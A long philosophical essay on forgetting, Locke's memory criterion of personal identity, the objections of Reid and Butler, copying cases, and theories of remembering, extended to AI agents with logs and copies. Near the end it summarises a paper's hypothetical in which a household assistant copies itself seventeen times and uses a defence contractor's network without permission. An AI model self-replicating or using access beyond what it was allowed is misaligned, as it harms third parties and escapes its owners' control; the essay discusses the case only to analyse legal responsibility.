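The late twentieth-century debate about public memory produced the claim that acting to change who you are requires forgetting. Paul Connerton, who worked on social anthropology at Cambridge, objected to the common assumption that remembering is always a virtue. H401's *Forms of Forgetting* (2014) similarly argues that there is no intrinsic reason to rank remembering above forgetting, and that the value of each depends on its social setting.

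Connerton distinguished seven types of forgetting in a 2008 essay. Dictatorships erase records of what they have done. Governments advise citizens to forget a war. Families that trace descent through men forget their female ancestors. Markets depend on buyers tiring of last year's goods. Many Germans after 1945 stayed silent about the recent past out of humiliation. People with too much information discard some of it, and Connerton includes Nietzsche's complaint about too much history in this type. Finally, people forget as part of forming a new identity.

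He did not mean to praise all seven types. In the later book chapter *Seven types of forgetting* (2012), he calls coerced forgetting one of the malign features of the twentieth century and notes that writers such as Primo Levi and Alexander Solzhenitsyn wrote in defiance of it.

The type concerned with identity is the most relevant here. In *Historical Amnesias* (2011), an interview with Kastner and Najafi, Connerton explains it with people who take on a new sexual identity or political allegiance. He says that thinking too long about their earlier attachments would often harm them, because the memories would clash with how they now live. They might do best to discard memories that no longer serve a practical purpose. His example is Saint Augustine, who would have suffered badly if he had dwelt on his life before his conversion.

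Augustine is an odd example of forgetting, because he spent much of the *Confessions*, written after his conversion, on his earlier life, including the pears he stole as a boy and the woman he lived with for years. He needed those memories to see himself as a convert, and he kept them by changing what they meant, which is closer to Nietzsche's plastic force than to discarding them. Members of Alcoholics Anonymous do something similar when they describe their drinking years at meetings. Connerton also says only that dwelling on the past would "often" be harmful, which makes forgetting useful to some people in some transitions. The identity in question is a self-conception, and the convert and the young thief are still one individual.

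Psychologists who replied to Connerton wanted fewer types of forgetting. Wessel and Moulds (2008), in *How many types of forgetting?*, suggest using a framework from research on individual autobiographical memory as a metaphor for what happens in cultural groups. Singer and Conway (2008), in *Should we forget forgetting?*, propose treating forgetting as a matter of how accessible a memory is relative to others in a larger store, with emotion, meaning and present goals influencing what comes to mind. This fits converts well, because their new goals would bring up different memories, and the old ones would surface less often but still be stored. It is a poor fit for dictatorships, since a regime that has burned the papers and killed the witnesses may have left no memories to access.

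### Does action require the past to be lost?

The argument from action has three steps. To act, a person needs a limited field of attention. A limited field requires most of her past to be absent from her mind. Therefore, most of her past must be lost.

The first step is hard to deny for humans, who can weigh only a few things at once and in limited time, but it is less certain that it holds for every possible agent. A mind that could weigh a lifetime of memories together, without delay or confusion, would not need a narrow field, and the limitless nature Nietzsche imagines is close to such a mind.

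The second step follows if "absent" means absent at the time of acting, which is the momentary forgetting that Ribot and James described. According to Ricoeur, Bergson compared memories that nobody is recalling to objects that nobody is perceiving, which still exist. By this analogy, a person doesn't have to erase other memories in order to concentrate.

So the conclusion follows only if ordinary people are as unable as Funes to shut out what they have stored. Laboratory experiments are needed to establish how far this is true.

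Most of these writers don't need memories to be erased. Bergson and Ricoeur need them only to be inaccessible, and Ricoeur's speaker of Hungarian depends on what she has stored. Nietzsche's doorkeeper needs only to keep the door shut for a while. Nietzsche's earlier essay is harder to classify, because he says that what the strong nature forgets "is there no more", which sounds like erasure. But in the same passage he asks people to remember as well as forget at the right time, and they can't remember what has been erased. Connerton's talk of discarding also suggests erasure, but his reason for it, that dwelling on the past is uncomfortable, supports only something milder.

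The best case for erasure comes from blocked memory. If a memory can drive a person's behaviour while it is out of mind, then keeping it out of mind won't free her, but erasing it might. Freud and Ricoeur instead recommend remembering the painful event, working through it and mourning what is lost. Freud's theory of repression is disputed, and erasing the memory of an event might leave the habit of picking fights untouched. A simpler argument is that erasure guarantees a person can't return to the record. As long as the sisters' old messages exist, the elder can reread them and become furious again. That is a good reason for some people to delete some things, but it doesn't show that people who keep everything can't act.

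A further objection is that the remembered past also guides and binds action. A general may do well to forget his doubts, but he needs to remember where the last army drowned. Nietzsche concedes this when he calls his man of passion blind to dangers and deaf to warnings. His own account of promising also shows that an agent needs to remember some of the past even when it is inconvenient. A person who forgot her past every night might be as contented as the herd, but she could not keep a promise. Ricoeur makes accountability part of being a capable human being, someone who can say that she did a thing and answer for it.

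This objection doesn't dispute the need for a limited field, but adds that the right memories have to enter it at the right moment. Erasure is worse for this than inaccessibility, because nobody can tell in advance which memories will be needed. In January the elder sister doesn't know which of the year's conversations she will have to answer for in June. A reminder from her sister may bring back the right one if it is still stored, but if it has been erased, she will have to rely on her sister's account.

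## Locke's memory criterion if nothing is forgotten

John Locke, writing more than three hundred years before Ricoeur, argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that accountability is the whole point of calling someone a person, and he made consciousness of past actions the test. If the test is memory, forgetting reduces how much of the past belongs to a person, and someone who forgot nothing should be the ideal case for Locke's theory. Perfect recall removes the best-known objection to the theory, but other objections remain, and one becomes stronger when memories can be copied.

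### Person, man and substance

Locke added his chapter on identity to the second edition of the *Essay* in 1694, at the urging of William Molyneux, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*. He thought people got confused because they ran three questions together: whether something is the same man, the same substance, or the same person. A man is a living body, which stays the same while one life continues through changing particles, as an oak does from sapling to great tree. The substance is whatever does the thinking, perhaps an immaterial soul. A person is a thinking being that "can consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, in different times and places". It does this by consciousness, and it is the same person as far back as that consciousness can reach.

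Locke imagines the soul of a prince entering the body of a cobbler with all the prince's memories. The neighbours would see the cobbler, and Locke agrees that he is the same man as the cobbler. But he is the same person as the prince, accountable only for what the prince did. Locke had met a man who believed that he had the soul of Socrates. Even if the man was right, he remembered nothing Socrates had done, so he was a different person. If Locke had remembered watching Noah's flood as he remembered watching the Thames overflow the previous winter, he would have been the person who watched the flood.

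Locke calls "person" a forensic term, meaning one used in judging people, to assign actions to whoever deserves praise or blame for them. In his best argument for tying responsibility to consciousness, he imagines a man punished now for something he did in an earlier life, of which he can have no consciousness, and asks how that punishment differs from being created miserable.

The question is a serious one, because pain is hard to see as punishment if the sufferer cannot connect it with anything he did. But it concerns whether punishing him is fair, and he might have done the deed even if punishing him is unfair. Memory is also not the only way to make the connection. A man who has forgotten hitting someone can watch a film of it, believe it and be ashamed.

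Locke accepted the awkward results of his view. If someone permanently loses the memory of part of his life, he is still the man who did those things but no longer the same person. Locke thought courts punish a drunkard for acts he doesn't remember only because they can prove he did them and he can't prove he has no memory of them. He expected that on the Day of Judgement no one would have to answer for what he knows nothing of. The elder sister no longer remembers what she wrote back during the quarrel over the house. If that memory has gone for good, Locke has to say that she is the same woman who wrote the message but a different person, whereas most people would say that she wrote it and forgot.

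### Pascal and the angels

Locke writes that consciousness is "interrupted always by forgetfulness", since nobody ever has the whole train of past actions in view, and even people with the best memories lose sight of one part while looking at another. If it all stayed present, few people would doubt that the same thing had been thinking in them throughout. Locke argues that the gaps raise a doubt only about whether the substance is the same. They don't affect whether the person is the same, because that depends on how far consciousness *can* reach, and he mentions memories that come back after twenty years.

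For Locke, a memory that cannot be recalled for a while still belongs to the person, but one that could never be recalled might as well have been erased, even if some trace of it survives.

Earlier in the *Essay*, Locke describes two kinds of near-perfect memory. Until his health failed, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal reportedly forgot nothing he had done, read or thought since reaching the age of reason, but he could recall his ideas only one after another. Locke supposes that some angels may keep all their past knowledge constantly before them, "as in one Picture". He thought this would be no small advantage to a thinking man, whereas William James would have expected it to stop him from thinking.

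Locke's account of the person requires only that each past action can be recalled, so a memory like Pascal's would be enough. A person need not keep every action in view, as the angels do. The theory therefore does not commit an ideal Lockean person to the fate of Funes.

### The brave officer

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid published the famous objection to Locke's criterion in 1785. His story gives only the order of events, and the dates here are added to make the logic easier to follow. In 1710 a schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. In 1725 the boy, now a young officer, captures an enemy standard in his first campaign and still remembers the flogging. By 1760 he is a general who remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging.

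Suppose that a later person is the same as an earlier one exactly when the later one can remember what the earlier one did. Then:

1. The officer of 1725 remembers the flogging, so he is the same person as the boy.
2. The general of 1760 remembers taking the standard, so he is the same person as the officer.
3. Identity is transitive, which means that if the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, then the general is the boy.
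4. The general can't remember the flogging, so he is not the boy.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other. George Berkeley had made the same objection in his dialogue *Alciphron* (1732), using a person whose ideas are gradually replaced instead of a soldier. Halfway through the period, the person has lost half of his original ideas and gained as many new ones. By the end, he has lost the other half too. The middle stage shares ideas with both the first and the last, but the first and last share none.

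Gordon-Roth (2019), in *Tracing Reid's 'Brave Officer' Objection Back to Berkeley*, argues that Berkeley was aiming at Locke's younger friend Anthony Collins, and that the objection works better against Collins, who held that memories tie a person's life together. On her reading, Locke's "consciousness" lasts while particular thoughts come and go, much as an animal's life lasts through many breaths. Remembering is a sign that the consciousness is the same, but doesn't make it the same. If so, the general could be the boy even if he has forgotten the flogging, and perfect recall would only supply better evidence that he is.

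This reading would save Locke from Reid's objection, but it leaves open what the lasting consciousness is. Yaffe (2011), in *Locke on Consciousness, Personal Identity and the Idea of Duration*, calls it "as undeniable as it is unhelpful" to say that Locke puts personal identity in sameness of consciousness. Locke also says that whatever he cannot recollect belongs to him no more than if some other being had done it, which fits badly with this reading. Whichever reading is right, the later dispute has mostly been about memory.

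### How perfect recall removes the contradiction

Let M(1710) be everything the boy can remember in 1710, including what is happening to him then, and define M(1725) and M(1760) the same way. In Reid's story, each collection overlaps with the next. Overlap is not transitive, as Berkeley's example shows, and the contradiction depends on that.

If the boy grows up forgetting nothing, each collection contains the whole of the one before:

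M(1710) ⊆ M(1725) ⊆ M(1760)

Containment *is* transitive. Everything in M(1710) is in M(1725), and everything in M(1725) is in M(1760), so the general remembers the flogging and line 4 is false. Adding more stages makes no difference, because the memories at each stage include all those from earlier stages, so Locke's criterion always agrees with the logic of identity when nothing is forgotten.

The proof requires only that the boy never lose a memory he once had, which is less than perfect recall because he may have failed to notice a great deal. Each memory must stay retrievable as well as stored, since Locke counts only what a person can bring to consciousness.

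Later defenders of Locke answered Reid's objection without assuming perfect recall. They proposed that the general is the same person as the boy if a chain of memories connects them, even if the general no longer remembers being the boy. The general remembers being the officer, and the officer remembered being the boy, which is enough to connect them. Reid's argument therefore gives no reason to think that persons have to remember everything.

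However, the chain makes the general the person who robbed the orchard, although he can't remember doing it, so Locke's question about the man punished for an earlier life now applies to him. Defending the chain therefore requires weakening the link between identity and responsibility, which was Locke's reason for bringing in consciousness. For a person who forgot nothing, identity could be transitive without weakening that link. No human being is known to have such a memory, so this advantage is only theoretical for people.

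### Whose past is it?

Bishop Joseph Butler made a different objection in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736). He thought it self-evident that consciousness of personal identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal identity". The historian of philosophy Michael Ayers notes that Leibniz had made much the same point earlier and less elegantly.

Suppose two old men in 1850 both seem to remember the retreat from Moscow. One marched in it, while the other has read about it so often that he believes he did. The first man is remembering and the second is deluded, because only the first was there. We therefore have to settle who was there before we can say who remembers. If memory then has to explain what makes the old man the same person as the young soldier, the explanation is circular.

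Perfect recall doesn't remove the circularity in Locke's memory criterion, because it covers only *one's own* past. A deluded man who could describe every hour of a soldier's life without a mistake would have perfect recall of it only if he had been that soldier.

Butler also thought Locke's view had the absurd consequence that a person has existed only at the moments, and done only the things, that he can remember. This would be harmless for someone who forgot nothing, since no moments would be missing. But Butler's main point, that remembering or forgetting can't alter the truth about what happened, would still hold. Even if memory and identity always went together, memory might only be evidence of identity, as fingerprints are. Reid agreed, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*, he held that memory is neither necessary nor sufficient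 for being the same person.

Locke himself raised the problem of false memories. Remembering an action means having a present representation of it, and he saw no reason why a mind could not represent as its own something "it never did, and was perhaps done by some other agent". People dream of things that never happened and believe them while asleep. Locke trusted that God, being good, would not transfer one creature's consciousness, and the punishment it brings, to another through a fatal error of theirs.

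Locke's worry is strange because, by his own criterion, anyone who really received the thief's consciousness of the theft would *be* the thief, and there would be no error for God to prevent. The worry makes sense only if something besides consciousness determines who committed the theft, as Butler believed.

Perfect recall also gives little protection against memories that come from someone else. It ensures that a person's memory of her own life is complete and accurate, but not that all her memories are of her own life. She could have another person's memory of committing a theft, accurate in every detail except that she was not the thief. If her memory had never failed her, she might be especially unlikely to suspect the mistake.

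### Clarke, Collins and the copied person

Collins faced the question of copying while defending the idea that matter can think, in pamphlets he exchanged with Samuel Clarke, a philosopher close to Isaac Newton, in 1707 and 1708. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anthony Collins* (2003) describes how Collins explained remembering at forty that someone had carried him to a fair when he was five, although his brain might no longer contain a single particle from that time. He reasoned that he must have revived the idea from time to time before the old particles were gone, and that each revival printed it on the new ones. On this account, memories that nobody revives disappear. Collins counted this in favour of his view, since one would expect a brain whose matter is always changing to forget gradually.

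Clarke replied that a property can't pass from one substance to another, so a new impression in different matter would not be a true memory of what the old matter did. Collins thought a representation could pass across, and he seems to have the better argument, since copying a letter doesn't make it untrue.

But if a memory can pass into new matter, it can pass into more than one body. Clarke argued against Collins that if God could restore a dead man at the resurrection by giving his consciousness to a new body, He could give it to several. Each resulting person would be the dead man, so they would all be the same person, which Clarke thought absurd. Butler made a similar complaint about writers who had stretched Locke's remarks, saying that in their view "any number of Persons whatever may be the same Person".

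Suppose that at noon on 1 June a machine records everything about a woman, A, destroys her body and builds two exact copies. B wakes up in Leeds and C in Lisbon. Both have perfect recall, and both remember borrowing £1,000 on 31 May. At three o'clock B insults a policeman, while C is eating lunch. Neither knows what the other is doing.

1. B remembers everything A did, so B is the same person as A.
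2. C remembers everything A did, so C is the same person as A.
3. If B is A and C is A, then B is C.
4. C can't remember the insult, and B can't remember the lunch, so B is not C.

This is Reid's contradiction again, but nobody has forgotten anything. M(A) is contained in both M(B) and M(C), but neither M(B) nor M(C) contains the other. With perfect recall, the memories at each stage of a single life include all those from earlier stages. Copying creates separate branches, and better memory can't make C remember the insult, because it isn't in her past.

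Someone might accept line 3 and say that B and C are one person in two places. Locke allows that a single consciousness could act in two bodies by turns, like a man with two suits of clothes. But he is imagining a consciousness that both bodies share, and B and C have shared nothing since noon. If they were one person, C could be taken to court for the insult.

It's no easier to say that only one of them is A. If the copies were imperfect, one might choose the woman who remembered more, but with exact copies there is no reason to choose either. The philosopher Philip Quinn deliberately described such a case, in which a person dies in 1978 and, on the morning of the day of judgement, two people each meet every condition for being him to exactly the same extent. More accurate memory makes this problem worse, because it removes the small differences that one could have used to choose between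 them.

The remaining answer is that neither woman is A. This is consistent, but if the machine in Lisbon had broken down, only B would have woken with A's memories, and a follower of Locke would have said that A had survived. B would have been exactly the same in either case, so it is hard to believe that whether she borrowed the £1,000 depends on whether the machine worked.

Some philosophers concluded that memory is not what makes someone the same person over time. The American theologian Jonathan Edwards, in notes reprinted as *Jonathan Edwards on Personal Identity*, thought God could annihilate him and then create another being with the same ideas. He took this to show that identity does not consist in sameness of consciousness, even when there is no second copy with an equal claim to be him.

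### Quasi-memory and what matters

In 1970 the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker offered a way around Butler's circularity objection. He defined quasi-memory, a state like memory that leaves open whose experience it came from. A person quasi-remembers an experience if she seems to remember it, somebody had it, and it caused her present state in the right way. Ordinary memory is the special case in which she had the experience herself.

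Since the definition doesn't mention identity, a follower of Locke can use it to explain identity. It also excludes the impression of the man who only read about the retreat from Moscow, because that impression came from books. Critics such as Schechtman doubt that one can remove the owner from a memory without changing the rest, since many memories make sense only within the life of the person who has them.

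An impression counts as a quasi-memory partly because of what caused it. Two women may have the same vivid impression of a theft, and we can tell which impression came from the thief's experience only by tracing their causes. Accurate recall doesn't supply this information, but a record of where each impression came from could.

The definition doesn't settle whether B or C is A. Both have quasi-memories of A's experiences, caused in the same way, so they have equally good claims to be her.

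The British philosopher Derek Parfit drew a more radical conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his version of the case, surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a new body, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. If only one operation had worked, most people would say that the man had survived. Parfit asked how a double success could count as a failure, since the man's relation to each patient is as good as it would have been with only one. Adding the second patient removes only identity, because one man can't be two. Parfit therefore decided that what matters in survival is not identity but psychological connection through memory, intention and character, whether it leads to one later person or several.

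If Parfit is right, A needn't fear the machine as she would death, even though neither B nor C is her. His view doesn't settle whether B and C owe the lender £500 each or £1,000 each, so somebody would have to make a rule for that.

Forgetting also matters on Parfit's view, because it weakens psychological connections, which come in degrees. He suggested that a convict who is now only weakly connected to the man who committed the crime might deserve less punishment. Perfect recall would keep memory connections at full strength for life. But character and aims could still change, so a woman who remembered every word of an old quarrel might have little else in common with the person who had it.

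### The same animal

Locke held that the continuing life of one body makes someone the same man or woman over time. The American philosopher Eric Olson argued in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each of us persists in the same way, as an organism that lasts as long as its life does. The animal sitting in the reader's chair has a working brain and presumably thinks. If the reader were something other than that animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair.

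On Olson's view, the general is the boy because one organism grew up, won battles and lost a memory. He would still be the boy if he had remembered the flogging or forgotten the whole campaign. A man who falls into a permanent coma still exists. In the copying example, A's life ended at noon, so B and C are new people with someone else's memories, and their equal claims to be A no longer matter.

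Butler came close to this when he wrote that a living being did what it did whether or not it remembers doing it. But he would not have based identity on the organism. He thought a tree that had exchanged all its particles in fifty years was the same tree only in a loose and popular sense, while persons are the same in a strict sense.

The organism view is simple, but it conflicts with what many people think about the prince and the cobbler. If the cobbler's body woke up with all the prince's memories, anxious about the prince's affairs, Olson would have to say that he was still the cobbler, with the delusion that he was the prince. The view is also only an account of what human beings are, so it doesn't cover persons who aren't organisms.

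### Agents with complete, copied logs

*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* says that Locke's theory "maps directly" to current agent memory systems, and compares Parfit's cases of division with the forking of agents. When a conversation outgrows the model's context window, the software often replaces the older messages with a summary, and the paper says the agent then behaves like a different entity from the one before. Locke said something similar about a man who has irretrievably lost the memory of part of his life. If the agent also kept a complete log that it could always search, and if fetching an entry from that log counts as remembering, no later stage would be cut off from an earlier one and Reid's contradiction would not arise.

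The paper's formal definition of identity doesn't mention memory. It treats two states of an agent as continuous if their answers to the same inputs differ by less than a fixed limit. Reid's contradiction arises again under this rule, because an agent might change by slightly less than the limit between January and February, and again between February and March, but by more than the limit over the two months. A fresh copy gives the same answers as the original, so any number of copies would count as continuous with it. The paper claims only what it calls functional identity, meaning consistent behaviour, values and knowledge. Neither result need be a fault for that purpose, but the definition shouldn't be read as a test of whether two states belong to the same agent.

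*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) comes closer to Locke's concern with responsibility. In its hypothetical case, set in 2030, a household assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to improve the home's internet connection, and they work alongside agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI calls because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The question is whether the assistant and its copies were one agent, because they started out identical, or eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

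Arbel and colleagues want an answer because a penalty deters only if it falls on the agent that did the wrong. Locke cared more about whether the one punished deserved it, and he restricted persons to beings capable of happiness and misery. Arbel and colleagues say their argument doesn't depend on AI systems being conscious.

Complete logs would help the FBI with anything that happened after the copying, provided each copy kept its own. An investigator might even be able to check whether an agent had any record of an act, which Locke thought only God could do in the drunkard's case. But if the assistant had broken into the network before making the copies, all eighteen logs would contain the same record of the break-in, and by Locke's criterion all eighteen agents would be equally guilty of it.

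Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. Each action would need the A-corp's unique digital certificate to have legal effect, and a court could take the A-corp's property. They predict that the systems running an A-corp would share control only with others that had the same goals, because they would otherwise risk losing the money and computing power they depended on. No A-corps exist yet, but they would give the law something to hold responsible without anyone having to decide which copy remembers the deed, much as a company still owes its debts after all its staff have changed.

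Better memory therefore makes Locke's criterion consistent for a single agent whose records don't branch, and it reduces the number of acts the agent could claim not to remember. It doesn't answer Butler's circularity objection, and it can't show whether a memory came from the agent's own past. Provenance is more useful than recall for establishing that. An agent with a complete log meets Locke's test better than any human could, but its copies meet it equally well, because exact memory removes the differences that might have favoured one over another.

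## Whether retrieving a record counts as remembering

An agent with a complete log passes Locke's test only if retrieving an entry counts as remembering. A similar doubt arises about people. The elder sister has forgotten what she wrote back during the quarrel over the house. If her assistant shows her the message, she will know what she wrote. A month later she may even picture herself typing it, but it isn't obvious that she remembers typing it. Causal theorists think she does only if the quarrel left something in her that now helps to produce the picture. Simulation theorists think it is enough that a reliable capacity to imagine her own past produces it.

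### The causal theory

The philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher gave the causal theory its standard form in *Remembering* (1966). They began with three conditions, which Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, restates roughly as follows. A person remembers an event if:

1. she now represents it, within certain limits of accuracy;
2. she observed it;
3. her experience of it helped to produce a state in her, or a series of states, that finally helped to produce her present representation.

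The third condition excludes stories that match the past only by luck. Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the causal theory?*, describe Roger, who sees a magic show, loses all his memories in an accident, and begins to make up stories about his past. One happens to match the show in every detail. Roger isn't remembering, because the show had no part in producing the story.

Martin and Deutscher saw that these conditions were still too easy to meet. In their example, Kent has an accident and tells his friend Gray about it. A second accident destroys Kent's memory of the first. Gray tells him what happened, and after a while Kent forgets that anyone told him and believes he remembers it. The first accident helped cause what he now pictures, since without it he would have had nothing to tell Gray. But Martin and Deutscher thought it clear that he doesn't remember the accident. Philosophers call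 this relearning. To exclude it, Martin and Deutscher required that the state an experience leaves in a person itself help produce her later representation of that experience. Kent doesn't meet this condition, because the second accident destroyed the state that the first one left in him.

This still allows for prompting. According to Michaelian and Robins, Martin and Deutscher cared about the role of outside information rather than its amount. A person who needs many hints may still be remembering, provided that a trace of the event helps produce what they recall. In Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment, for example, seeing the heading "weapons" on the answer page helped pupils recall "cannon", but the heading alone couldn't have told them that the list included "cannon" and not "sword".

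Martin and Deutscher added a condition because of another odd case. An experience leaves a man so suggestible that he believes whatever people tell him about his past, and someone happens to tell him about that very experience. The experience left a state in him that helps produce his belief, but that state would have made him accept a false story just as readily. They therefore required the state to be a "structural analogue" of the event, related to it somewhat as the grooves of a record are related to the music. Most later causal theorists think this goes too far in telling neuroscientists how brains store things, and require only a memory trace.

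On this theory, people can remember without knowing it. Martin and Deutscher imagine a painter who believes he is inventing a scene but is painting one he saw as a child and has forgotten seeing. They say he is remembering it. Kent makes the opposite mistake, believing he remembers when he doesn't. So a person's sincere report about whether they are remembering doesn't establish whether they are, and the same would be true of a report from an AI system.

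The best argument for the causal theory concerns evidence. If Gray and Kent both say that the lorry jumped the lights, a court may think it has two witnesses, but Kent is now repeating what Gray told him, and Gray heard it from Kent. If Kent had remembered the accident, he could have corrected Gray's mistakes. Robins compares remembering to eyewitness testimony and relearning to hearsay.

The main objection, from the science of memory, is that the theory seems to require a separate trace for each event, which Langland-Hassan calls a "monogamous" trace. Many researchers now think that traces are "promiscuous", meaning that many experiences shape a single trace and a person uses it to remember many events. Langland-Hassan gives the example of cooking saag paneer once, six months ago, which he remembers well. He first made steel-cut oatmeal only three months ago, but he has made it about once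 a week since and can't remember the first time, although he can picture it accurately. If each breakfast had left its own trace, the later ones shouldn't have made him forget the first.

A causal theorist can answer that all the traces survive but are too alike to tell apart. Langland-Hassan doubts that a brain would store many records it couldn't distinguish. That isn't a strong reply, because people store a good deal that they can't retrieve. He also acknowledges that some researchers still find evidence for separate traces. The objection therefore makes the causal theory depend on how brains turn out to work, but doesn't refute it.

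### The simulation theory

Kourken Michaelian dropped the requirement of a trace in *Mental Time Travel* (2016). On his simulation theory, to remember is to imagine an episode from one's own past, using a system that aims to do this and functions properly, meaning reliably. The system normally draws on traces, but none of them has to come from the remembered event. Michaelian even allows that a person can remember an event she was present for but didn't experience.

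Álvarez's *Remembering and relearning* describes two kinds of evidence behind the simulationist theory. One is research suggesting that people use the same brain system to recall the past and imagine the future. Imagining next summer doesn't require a trace of it, so simulationists see no need for a trace in recalling last summer. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because only last summer could have left a trace.

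The other evidence is that people build memories from several sources. The philosopher Jordi Fernández imagines vividly remembering his father shooting a rabbit. He pictures a silver buckle on his father's belt, which his father was wearing but which Fernández couldn't have seen from where he stood. He still seems to be remembering the shooting. Simulationists argue that if some of a memory can come from something other than the experience, it would be arbitrary to deny that all of it can. But this doesn't follow. An essay can be a student's own if she borrowed a few phrases from a friend's, but not if she copied all of it, even though nobody can say exactly how many borrowed phrases would be too many.

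If the simulation theory is right, Kent may well be remembering his accident, since listening to Gray is a good way of getting the past right. Michaelian has come to accept this. Langland-Hassan raises a more awkward case, in which his exercise log shows that he worked out 459 days ago. He has worn the same running shoes for two years and knows exactly what tying them looks like, so he can picture himself tying them that day, accurately and by a reliable method. The simulation theory seems to imply that he remembers doing it. Anyone with a full diary and a stock of familiar images would then come close to perfect recall, but not the kind people admire in Funes.

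Langland-Hassan admits that Michaelian could accept this too. An ordinary trip to the shops is harder for Michaelian to explain. Someone who has been to the same shop a hundred times can say, an hour later, what she did there today. She already had all the images she needed before she went, so something about today's visit must explain why she can now describe that visit in particular. Causal theorists say the visit left a trace. Simulationists need an explanation too, but the obvious one brings back the separate traces they had hoped to do without.

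### Views in between

Some philosophers still require that the event cause the memory but give up the idea of separate recordings. Supporters of distributed traces, such as John Sutton and Gerard O'Brien, think an experience adjusts many connections in the brain, each of which serves many memories. Robins objects that such traces have no separate histories. If an accident and a friend's description of it adjusted the same connections, nothing in the network would show which one a later mental image came from.

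Markus Werning proposes minimal traces, which link a memory to an earlier experience but carry no content, so the brain has to construct the content each time. He allows that a vicarious experience can sometimes leave such a trace. Álvarez argues that Gray's account might then give Kent one, and that Kent could be remembering after all. Álvarez thinks supporters of distributed traces face the same result, and that neither group has any reason to resist it except intuition. The court's interest in independent witnesses seems to be another reason, since the court would still have only one witness even if philosophers agreed to call Kent's state a memory.

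Langland-Hassan tries to save the causal theory by placing the link to the event outside the trace. He compares traces to stage props, which a theatre reuses across productions. Cooking saag paneer caused him to believe he had cooked it exactly once. He has kept that belief ever since, and it combines with his often-used images of the kitchen to produce his memory of the evening. This account explains the oatmeal case, because he lost the corresponding belief when he made oatmeal a second time. It also excludes Kent, whose belief about the accident comes from Gray.

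For familiar events, he suggests a link that soon fades. Jonah locks his flat, walks to the lift and wonders whether he locked the door. He has images of the scene from many other days, but because he saw it a minute ago, they come to mind unusually easily, and he takes this as a sign that it has just happened. In experiments by the psychologist Bruce Whittlesea, people read a short list of words and then said whether another word had been on it. They were more likely to say yes wrongly when the word was easier to make out on the screen. The effect largely disappeared once they knew that the researchers were varying the clarity. So people use ease as evidence of recent experience, but this doesn't show that ease can tie a memory to one event.

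Langland-Hassan presents both links only as ways memory might work. The first doesn't account for remembered details, because the belief that he has cooked a dish once contains nothing about how the evening went. If he also remembers that the spinach caught fire, something must have stored that detail at the time, and whatever stored it looks much like the separate trace he wanted to avoid.

Openshaw suggests in *(In defence of) preservationism and the previous awareness condition* that much of the dispute arises because the theories answer different questions. The first is what kind of mental process remembering is, which the simulation theory is best suited to answer. The second is which past event, if any, a person is remembering, and causal theorists can readily answer that it is the event that produced the trace. The third is when a person remembers an event accurately, which mainly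 concerns philosophers who treat remembering as a kind of knowledge. Openshaw illustrates the difference between the first two questions with someone hallucinating a pink elephant, who in one sense sees a pink elephant even though there is no elephant that she sees.

In the rabbit case, Openshaw's distinction lets us say that Fernández remembers the shooting and pictures the buckle correctly, but doesn't remember the buckle. But it doesn't resolve the disagreement over Kent. Martin and Deutscher deny that Kent remembers the accident, and Michaelian now sees no good reason to deny it.

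### Four cases from AI systems

The philosophers themselves gave the verdicts on Kent, the painter and the running shoes. Martin, Deutscher and Michaelian were writing about people, so this table applies their conditions to systems they didn't discuss. Its verdicts depend on the assumptions that a model observes a session by processing the text and that composing an answer about the past can count as imagining it. If observing requires conscious experience and models have none, the causal theorist's answer is "no" in every row.

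| Case | Causal theory | Simulation theory |
|---|---|---|
| A model reproduces training text from its weights | Not memory of an event; at most like knowing a poem by heart | No, since it represents no episode from its own past |
| An agent reads a verbatim log of its own session | Remembering if the log is part of the agent; otherwise closer to relearning | Yes, if the system is reliable about its own past |
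| It reads a summary written by another model | Closer to relearning, unless the other model is also part of the agent | Yes, on the same condition |
| It reads an entry about an event that never happened | No | Not successful remembering, though the process may be the same |

When a model recites a famous passage from its training data, it has something like a memory trace, because training changed the weights that produce the text. But it reproduces the words without representing any occasion of training on them. There may be no single occasion to represent, since a famous passage appears many times in the data. Much the same is true of a person who can recite the Lord's Prayer.

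The third case depends on the meaning of "a series of states" in Martin and Deutscher's third condition. Langland-Hassan takes the phrase to mean states of the same kind, because otherwise the series could run from Kent's brain to Gray's and back. A summary by a model that has only read the agent's log resembles what Gray tells Kent, since the information began with the agent. If that model instead took part in the session and wrote its own account, the case is closer to Robins's example, in which Pete forgets a rollercoaster ride and Peggy, who sat beside him, describes it as she experienced it. None of what Pete then knows about the ride comes from his own experience of it.

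A false entry doesn't produce successful remembering on either theory, and it isn't even a quasi-memory unless somebody had the experience. Michaelian thinks that the same kind of process produces accurate and inaccurate memories, so an otherwise reliable agent misled by one false entry would be remembering unsuccessfully. An agent whose store was full of false entries would be unreliable and so would not be remembering at all. The model may be unable to tell from an entry's text whether it is a log, a summary or an invention. It would need to know where the entry came from, and the entry may not include that information.

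### Otto's notebook and the agent's log

The log in the second case has what causal theorists look for in a trace. The session produced it, it concerns only that session, and its content stays the same until the agent uses it. But the log may not be a state *of the agent*. Andy Clark and David Chalmers's argument about Otto in *The Extended Mind* (1998) is directly relevant to this question.

In a thought experiment by Clark and Chalmers, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, also hears about it and looks up the address in his notebook before setting off. We would ordinarily say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto did too, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. He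 always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there. He also wrote the address down because he had accepted it at the time, though they were unsure whether this past acceptance mattered.

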